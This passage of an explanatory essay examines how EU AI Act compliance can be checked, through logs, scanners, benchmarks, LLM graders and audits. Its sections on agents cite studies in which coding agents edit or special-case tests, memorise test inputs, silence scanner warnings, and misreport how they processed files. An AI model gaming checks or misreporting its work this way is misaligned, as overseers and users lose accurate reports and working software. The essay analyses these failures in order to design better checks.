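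The log's tamper protection has limits too. It can reveal altered entries but not decisions that the logger never saw. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats these as separate questions, integrity and completeness. AIR Blackbox also protects its entries with codes calculated from a secret key. Alex K points out that, with this method in general, anyone who can verify a record can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. Complior instead uses separate keys for signing and verifying.

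### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents satisfy a check in ways its author didn't intend. The researchers altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, then told agents to follow the instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, for example by changing the test or writing code that treated the test case as an exception.

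On large, realistic tasks, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time when one test result had been altered and 54 per cent when the tests contradicted one another. On simpler problems, its pass rate fell from 92 to 1 per cent when the instructions told it to stop and explain any faulty test, instead of just asking it to pass them all. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these percentages don't describe current models.

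*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that agents could complete honestly. Each of its 30 projects had visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check filtering and grouping separately, while a hidden test needed both in one query. Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the hidden scores were often far lower. Claude Code's fell 43 to 48 percentage points short, depending on how the researchers organised its search for solutions. In the most blatant case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

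Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure. An agent that honestly builds each feature but makes a mistake connecting them would produce the same gap. The cause matters little to someone who relies on the visible score, since the software fails either way.

More capable models generally cheated more often on ImpossibleBench, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. On SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps. These results are compatible because a more capable model is better both at finding a way around an impossible test and at completing a task that can be done properly.

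Agents may also misreport how they worked. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports that models agreed to open files one at a time and then processed them in a batch. Claude Sonnet 4 did this in all ten of its trials. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which a model had followed the procedure. The paper has one author and tested older models, but it suggests that if an agent writes in a compliance report that it reviewed 50 decisions individually, someone should compare that statement with the record of the files it opened.

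### Agents and compliance checks

No published study appears to have asked a coding agent to pass an AI Act scanner and examined whether the resulting system kept better records or made fewer errors. The closest evidence comes from security scanners. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that rewarding a clean scan can favour rewrites that silence a warning without fixing the flaw.

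*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. In two of its methods, a scanner ran after each line a language model wrote. When the scanner raised a warning, the software deleted the flagged code, gave the model the warning and let it try again. The researchers then judged the finished programs without the scanner. The table gives results for two models on 73 Python tasks.

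| Model | How it received warnings | Program works and has no warnings | Program works and is judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | No warnings | 10.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | In its instructions | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | As a comment in the code | 22.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No warnings | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | In its instructions | 44.3% | 30.6% |
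| Qwen2.5-72B | As a comment in the code | 47.9% | 35.2% |

Four scanner-guided methods, each tested on three models, all appeared to work when judged by the scanner alone. The share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share judged both working and secure rose significantly in only two.

The target effect explains only part of this. The warnings were weak evidence of insecurity from the start: 47.6 per cent of the flagged working programs that DeepSeek wrote without guidance were insecure, compared with 45.5 per cent of all its working programs written that way. Many attempted fixes also broke the software. When Qwen's instructions included warnings, its programs were judged secure more often (56.6 per cent, up from 42.0), but fewer of them worked (62.6 per cent, down from 82.6). The security judgements are uncertain because a language model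 made them. They matched those of each of two human experts on just under three quarters of a sample, although the experts agreed with each other on only 66 per cent.

The same study shows that agents can follow a scanner's rules too readily. Some tasks required a web server to accept connections from other machines, which one rule flags as a risk. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave the task priority. An agent that tries to satisfy a faulty AI Act check could damage a working system in the same way.

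*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four coding agents on rules that open-source projects set for AI-written code. Where a project required contributors to disclose their use of AI, the agents did so correctly in 17 to 40 per cent of runs. After one message naming the rule they had broken, the rate rose to between 55 and 97 per cent. GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest rate, partly because it often named another company's model. A check that tested only whether a disclosure was present would have accepted those false disclosures.

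Another rule required contributors to run certain tests before submitting. GPT-5.3-Codex did this in 4 per cent of runs at first and in every run after the feedback. Yang and colleagues checked the record of commands for the tests rather than relying on the agent's claims. This is encouraging for compliance checks, because the agent satisfied the rule by actually running the tests. However, failed tests still counted as run, so the rule didn't ensure that the code was correct.

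### Symbols of compliance

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) described a similar problem in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because society expects them, and that these structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. To protect that legitimacy, organisations decouple the structures from their daily activities. The hiring company might appoint an AI ethics officer to reassure customers but exclude her from release decisions, where she could cause delays or discover that nobody follows the policy.

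In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power extended the idea to inspection. He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations reshape themselves to be easy to audit. PwC's review of Facebook's agreements with phone makers fits this description well. But Power built much of his argument from examples, which can show that audits become rituals but not how often this happens.

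Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that courts can come to accept symbols of compliance as compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and four colleagues analysed 1,024 American federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from structures such as a grievance procedure that an employer had not discriminated. They deferred to these structures most when the worker suing had little power, and when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe directly. Some of this deference may have been justified, because a grievance procedure that works is relevant evidence, and a court's written opinion may not reveal whether the procedure worked.

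An authority enforcing the AI Act could face the same temptation. It can't tell from a document whether a ranking system performs consistently, and when it sets a fine, it must consider the measures the company took. It could take generated policies as evidence of diligence, especially if it has few engineers.

The main reply to these theories is that measures adopted for show can create groups with a real interest in compliance. A company that appoints a compliance officer for show has still hired someone with professional standards, a budget to defend and a reason to ask questions. The best evidence comes from *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), in which Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly tracked diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Programmes that made particular people responsible, such as a committee or full-time staff, were followed by the broadest increases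 in the share of women and Black people in management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did the least. Employers chose their own programmes, so the more committed ones may have both appointed staff and promoted more women and Black people, but tracking each workplace over time reduces that problem.

This reply applies less well to documents that software writes. When a risk register took a week to prepare, the company had to assign someone to do it, and that person might learn something and object to a release. If software generates the register, the company doesn't have to assign anyone. An attached logger avoids part of this problem because it produces records without relying on anyone's commitment, although someone still has to read them.

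### Remedies

The simplest defence is to keep some of the check secret. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Companies also need to know what the law requires of them, so a regulator could publish the full standard and keep secret only which decisions it will ask a company to reconstruct. Anyone can read the code of the open-source scanners, so their patterns can't be kept secret.

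Changing the indicators regularly makes memorised answers less useful, but an agent can still run each new version of a scanner and edit the code until it passes. Replacing "import logging" with another weak indicator would help for a few months at most. It would also make scores from different years hard to compare and force honest teams to redo work. A second scanner may not help much either. Lunghi and colleagues found that their two scanners shared rules for the most common problems, so code that satisfied one tended to satisfy the other.

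In-depth random audits have the best evidence behind them, although it comes from other fields. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken reports an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to certainty reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost, so villages couldn't hide the losses just by improving their paperwork.

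In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues tested a reform of pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The reform assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI records are harder to measure than factory emissions, but an authority could copy all three changes.

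A rough calculation shows how often such audits would have to happen:

expected fine = chance of an audit × chance that it finds the problem × fine

As an invented example, suppose a company saves €200,000 by faking its records, an audit would detect this 80 per cent of the time, and the fine is €5 million. With a 2 per cent chance of an audit, the expected fine is €80,000, so faking pays. At 5 per cent, the expected fine equals the saving. The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which would lower the audit rate needed to deter faking, and the cost of the audits, which could be high if each one involves reconstructing 20 decisions.

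Penalties for false statements target fabrication. Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is much higher. The provision doesn't cover a false model card that a company shows only to customers, though other laws may.

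Inflated compliance scores can already lead to legal action in the United States. In 2025, Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle government allegations that included reporting a cybersecurity score of 98 for a computer environment that didn't exist. The settlement didn't establish liability. Penalties for false statements do little about minimal effort or careful framing, which may involve no false statement. They could also encourage companies to write vaguer documents, because a statement like "accuracy is monitored as appropriate" is very hard to disprove.

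Gates can also give people a way to report a failure instead of hiding it. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate of cheating on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A release gate could similarly let a developer record that the decision log is incomplete, explain why, and send the release to a named person for approval. The developer on a Friday deadline could then do this instead of adding an empty logger, and the company would have an accurate record of what was missing.

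## Checks that run the system or weigh its evidence

If a check only looks for a file, a developer can pass it by adding one. A test that asks a chatbot 500 questions is harder to fake, because the chatbot will answer correctly only if it works or if someone has trained it on the answers. Companies can run tests like this and can also have people or language models weigh the evidence about a system.

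Tests cover only part of what the AI Act requires. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the duties on high-risk systems into 48 requirements and lists 66 ways to verify them. It labels 53 of these as controls, which concern processes and documents, and 13 as tests, which measure the system. Model cards and logs come under controls, and human oversight has no tests.

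A company could test more than the labels indicate. For example, one control is to confirm that a person can take over from the system at any time. A recruiter at the hiring company could test this by overruling ten of the system's rejections and checking which letters the applicants receive. But several of the 13 tests check only whether testing took place, such as whether anyone has attacked the system to look for weaknesses, so a company could truthfully answer yes even if its system failed the test.

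Buscemi and colleagues applied their list to software at the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles. They describe suitable evidence for most items but give no test results. The example therefore shows that the list can organise an assessment but does not show that it would find faults.

### The 43 criteria of Governance-as-Code

Paul and Nandy's framework, Governance-as-Code, turns requirements like these into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. A company runs these checks as part of the process that builds and releases its software.

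| Module | Criteria | When it runs | Example of what it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | Before release | Whether each fine-tuning example has a recorded source |
| Risk registry | 8 | Before release | Whether a chatbot's source documents have changed since the last assessment |
| Robustness testing | 9 | At release | How many attacks the system resists |
| Output monitoring | 5 | At release | Whether advice changes with the user's age or gender |
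| Oversight hooks | 7 | In use | Whether people review enough answers |
| Audit logging | 7 | In use | Whether one identifier links all records of a request |

Some of the 43 are still presence checks, including the ones for the supplier's training-data summary and the company's set of bias probes. Software can also confirm that someone has written a justification for a pass mark, but not that the justification is sound.

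The pass mark for robustness shows how the framework handles the phrase "appropriate level" in Article 15. Paul and Nandy calculate it as follows:

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ (tau) is the share of attacks the system should resist. The baseline is the share the provider claims in its technical documentation, and δ (delta) is the largest drop the company will tolerate. The floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, eventually, a harmonised standard.

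Suppose a provider claims 96 per cent, the tolerated drop is 5 points and the floor is 85 per cent. The pass mark is then 91 per cent. If the tolerated drop were 15 points, the subtraction would give 81 per cent, so the floor of 85 per cent would apply.

Under this formula, a provider can lower its pass mark by claiming less. If the same provider claimed 88 per cent in its documentation, its pass mark would fall from 91 to 85, although customers might object to the lower claim. The framework also checks that the pass mark is no lower than the floor. The formula never produces a mark below the floor, so this check can only catch a mark entered by hand.

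### Eight signs of biased framing

The framework's bias test varies the user's apparent age, income, region and gender between requests. The table lists the eight features of the answers that the test compares.

| Feature | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Tone of the recommendation | How positive or negative the advice sounds |
| Framing of risk | Words of caution compared with words of opportunity |
| Certainty | How often words such as "may" appear |
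| Strength of the recommendation | Number of direct instructions |
| Reading level | Flesch–Kincaid school grade |
| Density of claims | Assertions per 100 tokens |
| Qualification | How often the answer has a disclaimer or is a refusal |
| Numerical detail | How many explicit figures the answer gives |

Paul and Nandy run a statistical test on each feature for differences between groups. With eight independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, an unbiased system would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so they apply Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several tests. The system passes if no feature differs significantly.

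A company can therefore make a pass more likely by sending fewer requests. Suppose a chatbot refuses to advise 10 per cent of younger users and 20 per cent of older ones. With 50 answers per group, an ordinary test would detect the difference less than a third of the time, even before the correction. With 500 answers per group, it would almost always detect it. To prevent this, the criterion needs a minimum number of requests, but Paul and Nandy don't set a general one.

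Some differences are also justified. A 75-year-old who asks about a 30-year loan may need more warnings than a 30-year-old. A chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong advice in the same tone would pass. Paul and Nandy call their eight features a simplification and accept that the features will miss other kinds of bias.

### Results on two company systems

Paul and Nandy first examined a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day from 84,000 documents. Lawyers and engineers had audited it by hand and confirmed eight problems, all of which the framework found. The manual audit took 72 hours. The framework's audit took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures it had flagged.

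The most telling problem concerned the document collection, which was rebuilt three times in six weeks. After the rebuilds, the share of answers with invented content on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent (from 16 answers to about 36), more than chance would normally produce. The chatbot's factsheet stayed unchanged.

The framework detected the first rebuild by comparing a hash of the documents with the one stored at the last assessment. Correcting a typo would also have changed the hash, so the change could show only that a new test was due. The 500 questions were needed to show that the answers had got worse.

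All eight problems began with something missing: a reassessment after the rebuilds, a record of each answer's temperature setting, enough human review, attack tests, information about who wrote the training examples, bias tests, an entry in the risk register, and a review of edited prompts. A good checklist could have found most of these gaps. Tests that ran the chatbot showed how serious three of them were by finding the invented content, successful attacks, and differences between groups in three of the eight framing features.

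The attack results are hard to interpret. In a suite of 200 attacks, 23 per cent extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8 per cent obtained prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy write that both rates "exceeded" the pass mark, although the mark is a minimum for the share of attacks resisted. They probably mean that resisting 77 and 92 per cent wasn't enough, but they don't publish the mark. If all 200 attacks count towards the 8 per cent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 13 per cent. A system near its pass mark could therefore fail one day and pass the next by chance.

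The second system wrote marketing copy, and the framework found all four problems that the manual audit had found. The system's safety filter blocked 99.2 per cent of overtly harmful text but let through 34 per cent of 150 subtly misleading claims. A company that ran only the first test would have reported that the filter worked very well. Three of the four findings cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which don't bind this system because it isn't high-risk. The fourth finding is that generated content lacks a machine-readable mark, which is a duty that does apply to the system.

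Finding all 12 problems is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the problems were selected at random, the framework's true detection rate could be as low as 78 per cent. Paul and Nandy evaluated their own framework, and they do not report its false alarms or whether they fixed the criteria before seeing the auditors' findings. They also do not report how long it took to connect the framework to the chatbot and write the probes, which a new user would have to add to the 18 hours.

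### How many answers people should review

The framework sets how closely people must supervise each action. An irreversible action needs a person's approval first, while a reversible one with moderate risk goes ahead and is queued for later review. People check a sample of the rest.

The chatbot's team read 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4 per cent. The framework calculated the rate needed "to detect a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence", and 0.4 per cent was far below it. Paul and Nandy don't publish the required rate, and the quoted phrase can mean several things.

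If 5 per cent of answers are faulty, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains at least one faulty answer is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 92 per cent for 50 answers and 95 per cent for 59, so on that reading the team was only nine answers short. The verdict under the criterion holds only for a more demanding task, such as one of the other two in the table. The last column is based on five minutes per review.

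| What the daily sample should do | Answers needed | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Include at least one faulty answer, 95% of the time, if 5% are faulty | 59 | 5 |
| Reveal a rise in faulty answers from 5% to 10%, four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm | About 150 | 12.5 |
| Estimate the share of faulty answers to within 5 percentage points | About 370 | 31 |

The time period also matters. A team that reads 50 answers a day has a 99 per cent chance of coming across a faulty one within two days.

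Expressing the requirement as a percentage of traffic is misleading, because a sample of 59 answers is almost equally informative whether it is drawn from 12,000 (0.5 per cent) or 1,200 (5 per cent). The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If they recognise four out of five, they need 74 answers for the same chance of catching one. A random sample can also miss a small group entirely. If people over 70 ask 1 per cent of the questions, a sample of 59 has a 55 per cent chance of including none of theirs.

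### Benchmarks matched to the Act

COMPL-AI, one of the tools in Tao and colleagues' survey, tests language models directly. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) describe its first version in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They linked the Act's principles to technical requirements and those requirements to benchmarks. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on each of 12 models, converted every result to a score between 0 and 1, and averaged the scores. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and the lowest was 0.72.

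Every model got a perfect score for protecting users' privacy, because the benchmark couldn't detect memorised personal data in any of them. Every model also scored at least 0.99 in the broader privacy category, which includes copyright. Without that category, GPT-4 Turbo's overall score would fall to 0.80 and Llama 2-7B's from 0.72 to 0.65. A test that can't detect a fault raises the total, much as an empty repository once got full marks on some of Scorecard's checks.

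Averaging also hides weaknesses. Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.37 on fairness but still got 0.74 overall, partly because it did very well on avoiding toxic text. Avoiding toxic text doesn't make up for a company discriminating against applicants.

Even a sound benchmark can measure something other than the legal duty. The Act requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. COMPL-AI puts 74 questions to the model and counts how often it denies being human. Yi-34B scored only 0.36, but a company using it could still inform every user with a clear notice above the chat window. Guldimann and colleagues couldn't account for such a notice because they tested models without the products around them. For the same reason, they set no technical requirements for human oversight.

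According to INSAIT (2024), one of the institutes behind COMPL-AI, a European Commission spokesperson welcomed the project as a first step in translating the Act into technical requirements. The comment wasn't an endorsement of the scores, which Guldimann and colleagues themselves say they can't convert into verdicts on compliance until there are concrete standards.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, is replacing benchmarks because of saturation, where most models score near the maximum, and contamination, where models have seen the questions in training, according to its project page. The developers warn against comparing scores from its two versions, even on the same benchmark.

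A benchmark score is therefore an indicator, like the import line, though usually a better one. Unlike a file search, it can also mislead because some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves with customers. Tests built from real requests should be harder to recognise.

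### Language models that grade documentation

A language model can read a provider's whole technical file, which a search for headings can't do. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely language models' compliance grades match those of legal experts. Almost no real documentation for the AI Act is public, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about imaginary systems. The excerpts covered eight high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and five articles of the Act. The researchers steered about two thirds of the excerpts towards a violation.

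Three legal experts from a team of six rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably doesn't comply) to 5 (very probably complies). Ten language models then rated the excerpts on the same scale. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement score was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The experts agreed with one another less closely, at 0.651 on a similar scale. This doesn't show that the model was better than a lawyer, because the researchers compared the model with the median of three experts, which evens out individual habits. Much of the disagreement came from one expert who was unusually strict and another who was unusually lenient. Some excerpts were also hard to judge, such as one about credit scoring that received a 1 and two 5s.

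Worryingly, the weaker models tended to be too lenient. o3 mini rated 54.2 per cent of excerpts higher than the experts' median and only 1.7 per cent lower. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but also less accurate overall. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

The main limitation is that the systems are imaginary, which a better model wouldn't change. Marino and colleagues could test whether a description sounds compliant, but not whether it is true. They warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a good grade. For example, a company that falsely claimed to review its logs every week might well receive a 5.

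Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, tested DoXpert and ChatGPT on the documentation of two real open-source systems, one for assessing credit and one for estimating medical expenses, and compared the results with the assessments of three legal experts. On their own, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 did poorly, especially on longer documents. DoXpert first finds the passages that answer each question and uses ChatGPT only to paraphrase them. Its scores correlated moderately with the experts' judgements.

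Grading can still amount to a presence check. The ChatGPT method, for example, split long documents into chunks, scored each chunk on each question and kept the highest score. A document could therefore get full marks on a question for one good paragraph, even if another chapter contradicted it.

Graders like these are cheap to run. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool that compares a detailed model card with five sets of rules, including the AI Act, in under two minutes for about $3. The 12 practitioners who tried it took an average of 28 minutes to fill in the card. At that price a company could check every draft of the card for gaps, as long as someone else checks whether its statements are true.

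### Continuous auditing

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, describes how to measure an AI system repeatedly throughout its life. A company first lists the rules that apply and the risks behind them. For each risk, it writes a requirement, chooses a metric and a threshold, and decides how often to measure. Software then collects the results, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. After a failure, the next round of measurements shows whether the repair worked.

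One risk for the hiring system might be that its ranking becomes less accurate for older applicants. The company could measure accuracy for applicants over 50 every month and set a minimum of 78 per cent. ETSI requires the company to justify that minimum by the system's intended use. The company must also identify sources of uncertainty in the measurement, including any AI in the testing tool. The same requirement would improve Paul and Nandy's robustness rule.

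Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a sound system has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test by bad luck, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one of 20 independent tests. Teams that get used to false alarms may rerun failed tests, which gives unsound systems more chances to pass. An unsound system with a 20 per cent chance of passing each time has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The company should therefore keep the result of every run and decide in advance how many repeats it will allow.

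ETSI acknowledges that the Act doesn't mandate this method. The specification isn't a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. The specification also allows self-assessment, in which the company records and announces its own status. The software can automatically query a supplier's results for the components it provides. This saves work, but a supplier's error then carries over into the customer's status unless someone tests the component again.

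### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, together with the evidence for each step. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long used a version called a safety case. Unlike a checklist, which records that evidence exists, an assurance case has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion.

Suppose the hiring company claims that it can explain any rejection from the past six months. As evidence, it reports that independent assessors correctly reconstructed 19 of 20 decisions from the logs. The argument is that these 20 decisions represent the rest, which assumes that the company picked them at random and hasn't changed its logging since.

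A critic can now challenge each part, which a tick beside "logging" would not have allowed. The assessors may have examined only decisions made before a new model arrived in May. Nineteen out of 20 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 76 to 99 per cent, so "any" is too strong. The company could respond by sampling more decisions or narrowing its claim.

An assurance case can still turn into paperwork. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft. In the Nimrod Review (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the accident. People involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the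 work as form-filling. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser that was supposed to catch such failings.

We can't tell from one accident how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform them rather than abolish them. He proposed calling them risk cases and making them shorter, so that the people who operate the aircraft would read and use them. An AI provider could apply the same lesson by naming in advance the results that would make it withdraw its claim and paying someone to look for them.

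### Which check to use for what

The figures below come from different systems and years, so they give only a rough idea of relative cost.

| Check | Reported cost | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of files and code | Seconds, often free | Finding what is missing | Reveals little about what is present |
| Language model that grades documents | About $3 for five sets of rules | Finding gaps in long documents | Can't tell whether a statement is true |
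| Tests on the running system | 45 minutes per release for Paul and Nandy's chatbot | Measuring accuracy, robustness and differences between groups | Covers only what the tests include |
| Manual audit | 72 hours for the same chatbot | Judging purpose, context and acceptable risk | Slow, and experts disagree |

Marino and colleagues cite an estimate that a compliance assessment costs €7,500 per system. Few companies would pay that after every change, but they can afford to run a scan each time. A failed scan is worth following up, since nearly all the failing systems in the earlier invented example had inadequate records. Passing systems need checking too, because auditors who examined ten of that example's passing systems at random would find inadequate records in about seven.

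Suppose the hiring company replaces its model. A date comparison shows within seconds that the model card is older than the new model. A test on past applications takes longer and shows that accuracy has fallen from 81 to 70 per cent for applicants over 50, while overall accuracy has hardly changed. Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision depends on the jobs it will be used for and who reviews the rejections.

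That person may also question the test itself. If "accurate" means matching the company's past hiring decisions, a model that reproduces an old prejudice against career changers would score well. No scan or benchmark built on those decisions would reveal the problem, but a recruiter who knows how the company used to hire might.
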